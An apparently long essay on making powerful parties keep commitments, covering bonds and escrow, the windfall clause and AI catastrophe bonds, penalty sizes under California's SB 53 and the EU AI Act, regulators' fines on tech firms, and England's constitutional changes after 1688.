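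The bond needs to be only as large as the gain from cheating that remains after other sanctions. In the opening example, the stronger party came out 1.1 ahead by cheating, even after losing the weaker party's cooperation. An interest-bearing deposit of 1.1 would remove that advantage if the party were certain to lose it after a breach and could not lose it otherwise. But a fixed bond may become too small. If the net gain from a breach doubles after the parties sign, the bond must double too. A weak enforcer should therefore ask for the right to demand a larger bond later, or for security whose value rises with the gain from a breach.

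### Who holds the bond, and who decides

A weaker party that holds the bond and also decides when to keep it has a reason to invent breaches. If it keeps the money whatever happens, p and q both equal 1, and the bond doesn't deter a breach, because the stronger party loses 222 either way and gains 100 by breaching. A stronger party that foresees this will refuse to post the bond.

If the stronger party keeps the security, the weaker party may be unable to collect it. Since 1977, US law has required coal companies to post a bond before they mine, and regulators release it as the companies restore the land. Some states let the companies that looked financially strongest guarantee their own obligations instead. Several of these companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, when only their own remaining assets backed the guarantees.

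The parties usually put the bond in escrow, where an independent holder keeps the money and releases it only on conditions they have agreed. The holder needs to be out of the stronger party's reach, because a government can seize a deposit from a bank on its own territory, and a large company can sway a bank by offering it far more future business than a small creditor can. Someone other than the holder, such as an arbitrator or an auditor who certifies breaches, should decide whether the stronger party has forfeited the bond, and should earn the same fee either way. The parties can reduce the weaker party's temptation to claim false breaches by paying it only its proven loss and sending the rest to a charity.

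The parties also have to decide what happens to the bond if neither side can prove anything. One rule is that the holder returns the money on a set date unless the weaker party proves a breach. This protects an honest party, but again leaves the weaker party to pursue the claim. The other is that the holder keeps the money until the stronger party proves that it complied. Suppose that switching to the second rule raises p, the chance of losing the bond after a breach, from 0.5 to 0.9, and q, the chance of losing it despite complying, from 0.05 to 0.2. The smallest effective bond falls from 222 to 143, but an honest party's expected loss rises from 11 to 29. The second rule suits a weak enforcer better when the stronger party holds the records, because an honest party can then easily prove that it complied.

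### Selling the right to the forfeited money

A party that intends to keep its word may still refuse to post a bond that it could lose by mistake. *Compensating Commitments* (Abramowicz and Ayres, 2010) proposes that the party sell an outsider the right to any money it forfeits, an arrangement the paper calls a compensating commitment bond. In the paper's example, a person who wants to lose thirty pounds in a year has a 10% chance of succeeding unaided and a 40% chance with $10,000 at stake. An investor should be willing to pay nearly $6,000 for the 60% chance of receiving the $10,000. The sale recovers most of the dieter's expected loss, but failing still leaves him $10,000 worse off than succeeding.

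Because the investor may have trouble collecting from a dieter who fails, one version of the scheme requires a $10,000 deposit at the start. The investor's $6,000 goes towards it, so the dieter has to add only $4,000. He gets the full $10,000 if he succeeds.

For the bond of 222, an investor who expects honest conduct would pay about 11 for the right to collect the bond if it is forfeited, which covers the honest party's expected loss. An investor who expects a breach would pay up to 111, so the weaker party can treat a high price as a warning. Abramowicz and Ayres suggest auctioning the right for this reason. If the winning bidder offers to pay $70 on success in exchange for receiving $100 on failure, the bid implies a 58.8% chance of success. They also apply the idea to governments, which could promise bondholders a dollar for every dollar of budget deficit.

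The investor has the money and the motive to prove a breach, as did the neighbour who took over an old man's claim in Iceland. But he also profits from a false accusation, and holders of a deficit bond would have a reason to lobby for more spending.

The investor may also release the stronger party from his claim in return for payment. Suppose the party is about to breach and offers him 50. He expects only 11 if it behaves honestly, so he accepts, and the party breaches and keeps the other 50. The weaker party, which the bond was meant to protect, has no say and receives nothing. The contract should therefore forbid releasing the bond without the weaker party's consent, and forbid the stronger party and its affiliates from buying the claim.

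### The windfall clause

The best-developed proposal for binding AI developers in advance comes from O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), they proposed that companies sign a binding promise to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits from AI. They suggest a rough threshold of annual profits equal to 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In a shorter version of the proposal, also titled *The Windfall Clause* (2019), the promise would take effect before any company had a serious prospect of earning so much.

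| Annual profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they assume world product will be $268 trillion. The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.4 trillion (about $24 billion) and $464 billion on the rest, for a total of $488 billion. When they wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company whose profits were high enough to reach the 1% band.

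The promise would normally be a contract with the body that distributes the money, which would accept duties in return, such as publicising the donations. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that even if the body accepted no duties, American courts could enforce the promise under promissory estoppel, a doctrine that binds people to promises they should expect others to rely on. The small payments below the 1% threshold would get companies used to paying and make it harder for them to claim later that they had never meant to be bound. Under Delaware law, shareholders would have about three years from the signing to challenge the promise.

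Companies might sign a windfall clause because a remote obligation costs little today and brings goodwill immediately. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models competition between developers and finds that companies benefit from joining in a wide range of scenarios, and join more often when the competition is more dangerous. They rarely want to withdraw after learning one another's capabilities. That is encouraging about companies still competing, but a company that has won and owes $488 billion faces the different choice of whether to pay.

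O'Keefe and colleagues accept that such a company would be among the most powerful agents in the world. It might defeat every lawsuit, find loopholes, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with strong enforcement, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in litigation. None of these measures is security, because under the basic clause the company keeps all its money until it is at its strongest, and the distributor must then collect what it is owed.

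*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of English law, explains why the distributor might recover little. A company could break the contract shortly before the windfall, perhaps by selling the technology, and a court would then have to value profits that did not yet exist. English courts disregard losses that are no more than "remote speculation", and a judge might well treat a forecast of such profits that way. The court could instead order the company to perform the contract, but not if the distributor had promised nothing in return or if the order would make the company break a contract with an innocent buyer.

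Full damages would not solve the problem either. A company that owes $488 billion and has a 70% chance of being made to pay after a breach expects to pay about $342 billion plus legal fees, so it does better by refusing unless enforcement is nearly certain. This argument rests on incentives rather than English law, but the points about remedies come from a student who recommends getting a barrister's opinion.

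The two sides also disagree about selling the technology. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a sale gains the company nothing, because the price counts as profit under the clause. In the student's counterexample, a major shareholder who privately expects a windfall has the company exchange the promising business unit for shares, not cash, in a corporation that has not signed the clause. The company then gives those shares to its own shareholders before anyone else knows what the unit is worth.

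*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* recommends that a panel of experts value the claim and that the company acknowledge in the contract that a windfall is a realistic prospect. But the company would want sceptics on the panel, and a court might strike out the acknowledgement as a penalty. A companion post, *England & Wales & Windfalls*, argues that the lack of remedies could make the agreement practically unenforceable.

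With p and q as before, securing the $488 billion would take a cash bond of about $1.1 trillion, which no young company could post. Shares are more promising, because they cost little to give away early and their value rises with the company's profits. An independent trustee that already held a tenth of the shares when the windfall came would not need a court to award them. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss versions of the clause that pay in shares, and the student favours these versions because English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over unique shares than to pay money.

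Shares provide only partial security. O'Keefe and colleagues would make them non-voting to avoid legal difficulties, so the trustee could not vote against managers who moved the best assets elsewhere, though the managers would still owe the trustee legal duties as a shareholder. A limit that the company itself controls is weaker still. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment, then dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

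### Safety bonds, escrow and compulsory insurance

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 deal mostly with the harm AI might do. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) adapts catastrophe bonds, which insurers use to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors place money in a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them a yearly fee. If a specified disaster happens, the entity pays out the money and the investors lose it. The proposal estimates the fee at 10% to 14% of the sum covered, so five developers paying about $10 million a year each could support a fund of $350 million to $500 million.

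A catastrophe bond works as insurance, despite its name. The money at risk belongs to the investors, so a careless developer does not lose it. The developer's incentive to take care comes from its fee, which would depend on an independent safety rating. For a developer with $100 million of cover, a fee of 14% instead of 10% would add $4 million a year, less than 0.1% of Anthropic's reported revenue in 2025. Security that the developer would lose could deter far more, though it might leave victims with less if the developer could afford only a small amount.

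The choice of trigger affects p and q. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources beyond a set limit, allows quick payment but may be a poor sign of real harm. Counting losses across the whole industry avoids disputes over who caused them, but makes every developer pay for one developer's carelessness. AI Frontiers suggests moving the money into escrow after a measurable failure, then having a court confirm liability before anyone receives it. This would stop a developer from spending the money during a long trial and protect it from losing the money over a false alarm.

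*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) makes a similar proposal for present-day AI systems. Investors would demand a higher return for systems with a larger expected impact or less predictable behaviour, which would raise the developer's cost of capital.

Other proposals create liability without security. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill under which victims of a catastrophe would not have to prove that the developer was at fault. The bill counts $1 billion of property damage as catastrophic, which is at least twice the size of the fund that AI Frontiers envisages. The paper lists provisions for private lawsuits and civil penalties, but none for a bond, escrow or compulsory insurance. Victims could therefore win a judgment against a developer that could not pay it.

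As of early October 2026, no government appears to have required frontier developers to post a bond or buy catastrophe insurance. According to ARI (2026), an American policy group, three states have enacted laws on developers' safety frameworks, and Congress is considering many measures of its own. California's law requires large developers to report risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that it does not focus on liability for harm. A bipartisan federal bill would require independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

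AI Frontiers suggests that regulators could make insurance a condition of a licence, as they do for nuclear plants and offshore drilling. A regulator with that power could also require a forfeitable bond, because the developer would need the licence more than the money. Without such a rule, a developer that posts a bond ties up capital while its rivals can spend theirs on computing power.

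## Setting a penalty large enough for a rich party

An employer who has posted no deposit may still owe a penalty after he withholds wages. Suppose he withholds 100 from each labourer, and one labourer in four takes him to court and wins. If the court makes him pay only the missing 100, he gains 75 on average from each labourer he cheats. To deter him, the penalty must also offset what he gains from the labourers who never sue.

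### The deterrence condition

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break a rule when they expect to do better by breaking it than by using their time and money in some other way. Someone who earns Y from an offence, and suffers a punishment worth f with probability p, has an expected utility of

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where U measures how much he values a given sum. For a company that cares only about its average profit, U(Y) is simply Y, and the expression becomes Y − pf. If a breach earns G more than keeping the commitment would, the company gains nothing from it as long as

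pf ≥ G, or f ≥ G/p.

Suppose an AI developer gains $100 million by releasing a model before finishing the safety tests it promised, and the chance of a penalty is 30%. To deter the developer, the penalty must exceed $100 million divided by 0.3, or about $333 million. A penalty of $200 million, twice the gain, would still leave the developer $40 million ahead on average.

The 30% is the chance of discovery multiplied by the chance of winning afterwards. If outsiders discover 60% of such breaches and an enforcer wins half of the resulting cases, p is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If outsiders discovered 90%, p would rise to 0.45 and a penalty of $222 million would be enough.

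In Becker's model, the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity only if offenders like risk. For a company that is indifferent to risk, the two matter equally. Becker noted that judges commonly believe certainty deters more.

The condition also assumes that the company pays at once. If it can delay payment for seven years while earning 10% a year on the money, a penalty of $333 million costs it about $171 million in today's terms. The penalty would then have to be about $650 million to have the same effect. Charging interest from the date of the breach removes the advantage of delay. Companies that appeal against a European Commission fine have to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

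### Wealth and gain

Deterring a profit-seeking company does not require a larger penalty merely because the company is rich. If one developer has $1 billion in the bank and another has $100 billion, and each would gain $100 million from a breach, a penalty just above $333 million deters both. Kenneth Abraham and John Jeffries argue in *Punitive Damages and the Rule of Law* that a defendant's wealth is irrelevant to deterrence, and that courts should not admit evidence of it when setting punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation.

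For individuals, wealth may matter, because a parking fine that would deter a poor driver can fail to deter a rich one. In *Reflections on Optimal Punishment, or: Should the Rich Pay Higher Fines?*, Friedman (1981) shows that the best punishment can be higher or lower than the damage done, depending partly on what it costs to deter one more offence.

A company's size matters when it increases the gain from breaking a commitment. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.65 billion a month, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. An early release that added 2% to one month's revenue would bring in about $113 million before costs. At the company's average monthly revenue in 2025, 2% would have been less than $8 million.

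A rich company can also afford to delay a penalty by litigating for years against an enforcer with a small annual budget. If the law caps the penalty at a fixed sum, the company can grow until that sum is trivial to it.

### SB 53 and the EU AI Act

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The law defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

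*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation and ties the amount to severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report a serious incident, making a misleading statement about risk, and failing to follow the company's own framework. Only the state's attorney general may sue for the penalty.

Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied penalties to the cost of computing power. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts SB 1047's limits at 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have owed $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

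Under *Article 101* of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore sets the maximum only for providers with turnover below €500 million. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains that the percentage applies to the turnover of the whole corporate group. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

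The last three columns below are arithmetic based on reported revenue. They show legal maximums, and an actual fine could be much smaller.

| Revenue used | Amount reported | SB 53's $1 million as a share | 3% of the amount | Largest gain that the 3% deters at a 30% chance of sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.585 billion | 0.022% | $138 million | $41 million |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | 0.008% | $392 million | $118 million |
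| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | 0.003% | $997 million | $299 million |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | 0.010% | $300 million | $90 million |

Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus for a share offering, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. OpenAI's figures come from press reports. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives the annual figure, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives the quarterly one, citing an unnamed person. A fine imposed in 2026 would depend on the 2025 figures. The other two rows cover only part of a year, so they give a minimum for the cap on a fine imposed in 2027.

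The maximum SB 53 penalty for a single violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter. At a 30% chance of sanction, that penalty deters only gains of up to $300,000. To reach $333 million in penalties, the attorney general would have to prove 334 separate violations, and it is unclear from the statute whether skipping five promised tests counts as one violation or five.

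The European cap is far higher, but because it is based on past revenue, it can be too low for a fast-growing company. In the example of the early release, OpenAI's 2025 revenue allows a large enough fine but Anthropic's does not, even though Anthropic earned about seven times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in all of 2025. The cap may also be higher than deterrence requires for a large group. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue above $400 billion in 2025, so its cap is over $12 billion even if Google would gain no more than OpenAI from an early release.

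An annualised run rate can't substitute for turnover, because it projects a recent period's revenue over a full year and so includes money the company has not earned. OpenAI told investors in September 2026 that its run rate was about $50 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report. Three per cent of that is $1.5 billion, nearly four times the cap based on its 2025 revenue. According to the same report, Anthropic counts its sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. Two companies with identical sales could therefore face different caps.

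### Remedies beyond a single fine

| Remedy | Failure it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Daily penalty | The company pays a fine and continues the breach | A ceiling on the total may make it affordable |
| Surrender of profits | The gain turns out to be larger than the fine | Too small to deter on its own, and hard to calculate |
| Court order | Money cannot repair the harm | Someone has to check compliance |
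| Loss of market access | The company treats fines as a cost of doing business | Customers lose the product too |
| Personal liability | Managers gain from the breach while shareholders pay | Managers have more reason to hide evidence |

Suppose the developer has paid its fine but still earns $2 million a day from the breach. The fine no longer gives it a reason to stop, because stopping won't bring the money back. A daily penalty above $2 million does, because it exceeds what the developer gains by continuing. The penalty doesn't need to be several times the gain, because the enforcer has already proved the breach. Article 101 refers to periodic penalty payments but sets no daily rate.

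Surrender of profits spares the enforcer from having to estimate the gain in advance. On its own it deters nobody who has a chance of escaping, since a developer that risks only its $100 million gain still expects to keep $70 million. It has to come with a penalty F large enough that p(G + F) ≥ G, which means

F ≥ G(1 − p)/p.

In the example, this is about $233 million on top of the surrendered $100 million, for the same total of $333 million. Profits may also be hard to find in a company that loses money. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it could argue that an early release earned no profit, even if the release won customers who will stay for years. A court would then need another measure of the gain, such as the extra revenue.

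A court can order the developer to finish the tests or isolate the system it runs them on. Such an order comes closest to giving the weaker party what the developer promised, but it has to be as precise as a well-written clause. Enforcers often combine remedies. In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, California is seeking both court-ordered changes and surrendered profits, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

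The penalty of losing access to a market grows with the company, so legislatures don't have to keep raising it as they would a cap on fines. A developer that earns $8 billion of its $40 billion annual revenue in one region would lose that $8 billion each year it was excluded. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and Article 101 lets it fine a provider that does not comply. The threat of exclusion is less believable if local hospitals and businesses depend on the model, because removing it would harm them too.

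Personal liability helps when managers gain from a violation that the company is later punished for. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Punitive Damages*, argue that punitive damages against corporations often fall on shareholders and customers without adding to the punishment of the employees responsible. A manager who earns a $5 million bonus for an early release may have left before the company pays anything. If his chance of being sanctioned is 30%, deterring him would take a personal fine of nearly $17 million, which may be more than he owns. The law may then need to ban him from the industry or imprison him, and it also has to stop the company from reimbursing him.

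### Objections to very large penalties

A penalty high enough to prevent every breach may also prevent some that do more good than harm. Shavell's *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* sets out the usual economic rule that liability should equal the harm, so that companies take appropriate care and prices reflect the full cost to society. A court would divide the harm by p, the probability that a breach is sanctioned. If an early release harms others by $20 million and gains the developer $100 million, the harm-based penalty is $67 million. The developer releases the model and pays the penalty, and the gain exceeds the harm by $80 million.

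This argument is good when a court can measure the harm. Skipping a safety test may do no harm a hundred times and enormous harm the next time, so nobody can estimate the harm with confidence. The developer's gain is usually easier to estimate. With a penalty based on that gain, the developer can still ask those who rely on the promise to waive the test, which gives them a say in whether the exception is worthwhile.

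As with a bond, an honest developer may lose money by mistake, and it may cancel useful releases if it expects to lose more this way than the releases would earn. SB 53 reduces this risk by exempting statements about catastrophic risk that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

A larger penalty can also weaken the commitment. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework has to cover but lets the developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards. If breaking the framework could cost $333 million instead of $1 million, the company's lawyers would have good reason to advise promising less. A legislature that raises the penalty should also set minimum standards for what the developer promises.

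Limited liability restricts how much any penalty can deter a company, because its owners can lose no more than the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion considers a release that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the owners' expected loss is only $1 billion, so they would still come out ahead if the release earned them $5 billion. Raising the legal penalty doesn't help, since there is nothing more to take, and a bond has the same limit if the developer pays for it. A court order blocking the release avoids this problem. Ordinary fines, however, are easier to collect from a rich company. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026 and could have paid any amount in the table.

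The enforcer may also settle for too little. In the example, an enforcer that has discovered the breach has a 50% chance of winning $333 million, so the case is worth about $167 million. Settling for that amount preserves the deterrent, because the developer's expected loss is still 60% of $167 million, or $100 million. But if a trial would cost the enforcer $30 million, it does better to accept anything above $137 million, and the developer's expected loss could fall to about $82 million. An agency that needs to avoid losing might take $50 million, which reduces the expected loss to $30 million.

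*Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) distinguishes fixed enforcement costs from those that rise with the number of offenders. The second kind pushes an agency to settle, since each new case takes money from the others. A rule that makes a losing company pay the agency's legal costs reduces this pressure, though the agency still bears them if it loses. The agency could also publish the minimum settlement it will accept, or be required to get a judge's approval for anything lower.

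### What large fines have changed

Microsoft's dispute with the European Commission shows that a single fine may not be enough to make a company comply. In 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to give competitors the technical information they needed to make their servers work with Windows. Microsoft did not fully comply, so the Commission fined it €1.5 million a day for 187 days, a total of €280.5 million. A further penalty of €899 million, which a court later reduced to €860 million, covered the period until October 2007, when Microsoft sharply cut what it charged for the information. A court had upheld the original decision the month before, so the daily penalties may not have been the only reason for the cut.

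In 2009 Microsoft promised to offer Windows users in Europe a choice of web browsers, but for 14 months from 2011 it did not offer the choice to about 15 million of them. Microsoft blamed a technical error and paid a fine of €561 million, about 1% of its annual revenue. The Commission had relied on Microsoft's own reports of compliance. If Microsoft's explanation is true, earlier penalties of well over €1 billion had not made the company check carefully enough.

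Apple has twice changed its terms under the threat of recurring penalties. In 2022 the Dutch competition authority charged Apple €5 million a week for restricting payment methods in dating apps. This was less than 0.1% of Apple's weekly revenue, and Apple let the penalties reach their €50 million limit before changing its terms to the authority's satisfaction that June. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million for preventing app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers, and threatened further penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, or more than $50 million a day. Apple announced new terms two months later while continuing to contest the decision. Apple responded faster to the larger threat, though the two disputes concerned different rules.

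Google's record is harder to interpret. After the Commission fined it €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, Google let competing services bid for places in the same part of its search results. Competitors complained that this helped them little, and in 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Google was still favouring its own services. The same year, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising technology. That conduct began in 2014, before the first fine, but continued for years afterwards, so the earlier fines evidently did not persuade Google to stop.

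Excluding a company from a market has changed its conduct quickly at least once. When Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023, the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The changes were modest, and Italy was a small part of OpenAI's market.

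Private claims can also cost a company more than regulators may fine it. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is about a third of its 2025 revenue and eleven times the 3% cap calculated from that revenue. The settlement was so large because it covered nearly half a million books at roughly $3,000 each. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to stop training models on books it had obtained lawfully.

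These cases probably make fines look less effective than they are, because they all involve companies that enforcers caught, and breaches that a fine deterred leave no record. They do suggest that companies change the specific practice an order describes more readily than the business that made it profitable. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, for breaking an earlier privacy order. Its share price rose on the news. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, and one objected that Facebook could pay and still profit from the same business model. The settlement included a new order that required Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance every quarter, with personal penalties if he did so falsely. In 2023 the commission alleged that Facebook had not fully complied with that order either, which the company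 disputed.

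## Dividing power inside the stronger party

An employer who decides to withhold wages may need a foreman to turn the labourers away and a bookkeeper to alter the accounts. If either refuses, the labourers gain an ally they did not have to pay. Fines, bonds and boycotts apply to the stronger party as a whole, but it may also be possible to give some people inside it the power and a reason to stop a breach. Economists and political scientists have studied this most closely in the English monarchy, whose kings had trouble borrowing because nobody could make them repay.

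### A ruler too strong to promise

A state strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to seize it. *The Paradox of Omnipotence* (Law 2005) compares the problem to the question of whether God can make a stone that he cannot lift. If a king can make and unmake any law, he can unmake the one that obliges him to repay a loan. Creditors know this, so they lend less or charge more interest. Suppose a lender can safely earn 4% elsewhere and sees a one-in-five chance that the king will repay nothing. He has to charge 30% to earn the same return on average, because 0.8 × 1.30 = 1.04. If he put the chance at one in fifty, about 6% would be enough.

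A king who wants to borrow again has some reason to repay. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that this reason fails when a war threatens his throne, because he then discounts future loans heavily just as his need for money rises. They add that medieval rulers often repudiated their debts when a more plentiful source of funds appeared. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale.

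The Stuart kings, who came to the English throne in 1603, repeatedly broke their financial promises. In 1617 James I raised nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, then refused to return the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. They did not get their money back until 1628. James also sold the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to create only a fixed number. He then sold more, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. In 1640 his son's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety.

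The courts gave creditors little protection. The king could dismiss judges at will, and the Stuarts removed chief justices who ruled against them. The king could also use proclamations to move a dispute out of the ordinary courts, and the Star Chamber, a court he controlled, then made the final decision.

Supporters face the same risk as lenders. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, treats a leader's temptation to deny what he owes past supporters as a central problem of politics. In his model, a leader who answers to nobody can recruit only limited support, and he does better by organising his supporters into a court that could depose him. This gives a strong party a selfish reason to accept an internal check, at least while it needs recruits.

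### What Parliament and the courts gained after 1688

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Dutch ruler William of Orange landed with an army, and James II lost the throne. Parliament offered the crown to William and his wife Mary and changed its terms. Only Parliament could now raise taxes, and it could refuse and audit the Crown's spending. The king could no longer call and dismiss Parliament entirely as he pleased, and he lost the special courts that had enforced his proclamations. Judges kept their posts unless a court convicted them of a crime or both houses of Parliament voted to remove them.

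North and Weingast give two reasons why the king observed these limits. Parliament had removed two kings within forty years, so the threat to remove a third was believable. Parliament also gave William enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France, so he gained from the arrangement too.

Lenders gained another safeguard in 1694, when subscribers to a government loan formed the Bank of England. The Bank managed the government's loan accounts and could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, and the government would have lost its main source of new loans.

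North and Weingast argue that Parliament refrained from robbing people itself partly because taking public money for private benefit now required several bodies to agree. The Crown had to propose the expenditure, the Commons had to grant it and the Lords had to assent. Independent courts could also protect private rights, and the ruling coalition drew support from merchants, who wanted the government to leave their business alone.

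Law replies that the settlement moved the problem from the Crown to Parliament, which can still repeal any law it makes. North and Weingast acknowledge that the Crown lost power in the later eighteenth century, which weakened its check on Parliament. But Parliament had hundreds of members with different interests, so it could be less likely than a single monarch to break a promise, even if neither was legally bound.

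### The figures and their critics

The government borrowed far more after 1688, and eventually at much lower rates.

| Year | Government debt | Interest on new borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | About £1 million | 6% to 30%, for small short-term loans |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% (1721) |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3% (1731) |

The debt rose from 2–3% of national income in 1688 to about 40% in 1697. More borrowing would normally push interest rates up, so North and Weingast infer from the later fall in rates that lenders had come to trust the government more.

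The interest figures are less reliable than the debt figures because they compare very different kinds of loan. The series starts at 14% in 1693, but that loan paid lenders an income for life and never returned the principal. In March 1694 the government took a lottery loan at 14% and the loan that founded the Bank at 8%, so the gap between those rates can't reflect a sudden gain in trust.

In *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt: Britain 1690-1790*, Sussman and Yafeh (2006) found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Glorious Revolution, partly because of wars and instability. British rates moved with Dutch rates, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. They conclude that financial markets do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

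Other critics dispute the cause. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, reviews evidence from economic historian Gregory Clark that returns on farmland were stable throughout the seventeenth century, which is hard to explain if owners feared confiscation. The City of London, which borrowed on its own account, was already paying as little as 4% around 1680, so private borrowers could borrow cheaply before 1688. The City's low rates are still compatible with North and Weingast's narrower claim, since lenders could have trusted the City but not the king.

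Historians also find that many of the reforms came before or after the Revolution. Important changes to taxation date from the Civil War of the 1640s, and Parliament wrote the judges' security of tenure into law only in 1701. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, accepts that the critics have a case against the reforms North and Weingast chose, but argues that a different set made 1688 a turning point. Law also cites the political scientist David Stasavage, who attributes part of the volatility in interest rates to changes in which party controlled Parliament. On that view, a veto reassured lenders only when people who shared their interests held it.

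The growth of the debt is good evidence that lenders expected repayment, but constitutional limits may not have been the main reason, because collecting more tax also makes a government a safer borrower.

### Weingast's model of divided subjects

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models policing a ruler as a coordination problem among groups of citizens. The ruler can survive resistance from one group but falls if the groups resist together. Wronging everyone gives them all a reason to resist, so the ruler may do better by wronging one group and sharing the proceeds with another.

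Suppose, for illustration, that if the ruler respects everyone's rights, he gets 2 and groups A and B get 8 each. He could instead take 3 from B, keep 2 and give 1 to A. A group that resists loses 1. If both resist, he loses power, B recovers its property and A loses its bribe.

| | B resists | B gives in |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | Ruler 0, A 7, B 7 | Ruler 4, A 8, B 5 |
| A stays out | Ruler 4, A 9, B 4 | Ruler 4, A 9, B 5 |

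If the groups face this choice only once, A does better by staying out, whatever B does. B expects this and gives in, since resisting alone would leave it with 4 instead of 5. The ruler therefore robs B and gets 4. This is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own choice.

If the game repeats, there is a second equilibrium in which the ruler robs nobody. Each group resists a wrong to either of them, and both know that if one fails to help, they will never resist together again. By helping B, A gives up 2 now, because it gets 7 instead of 9. If A refuses, the ruler robs one of them in every later period. With an equal chance of being the victim, A can then expect an average of 7 per period, compared with 8 if the ruler respects both. A therefore helps if

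δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 2/3,

where δ is again the discount factor. The ruler knows that they will both resist, so he leaves them alone and keeps his 2. The first equilibrium is still possible when the game repeats, so the same groups with the same payoffs can end up with either kind of ruler.

The result depends on how likely A thinks it is to be the next victim. If A expects to be the victim with probability w in each period after cooperation breaks down, its average payoff falls to 9 − 4w. Helping B then earns A an extra 4w − 1 in each later period, which is positive only if w is above one quarter. A group that expects to be the victim less often than that never helps, however patient it is.

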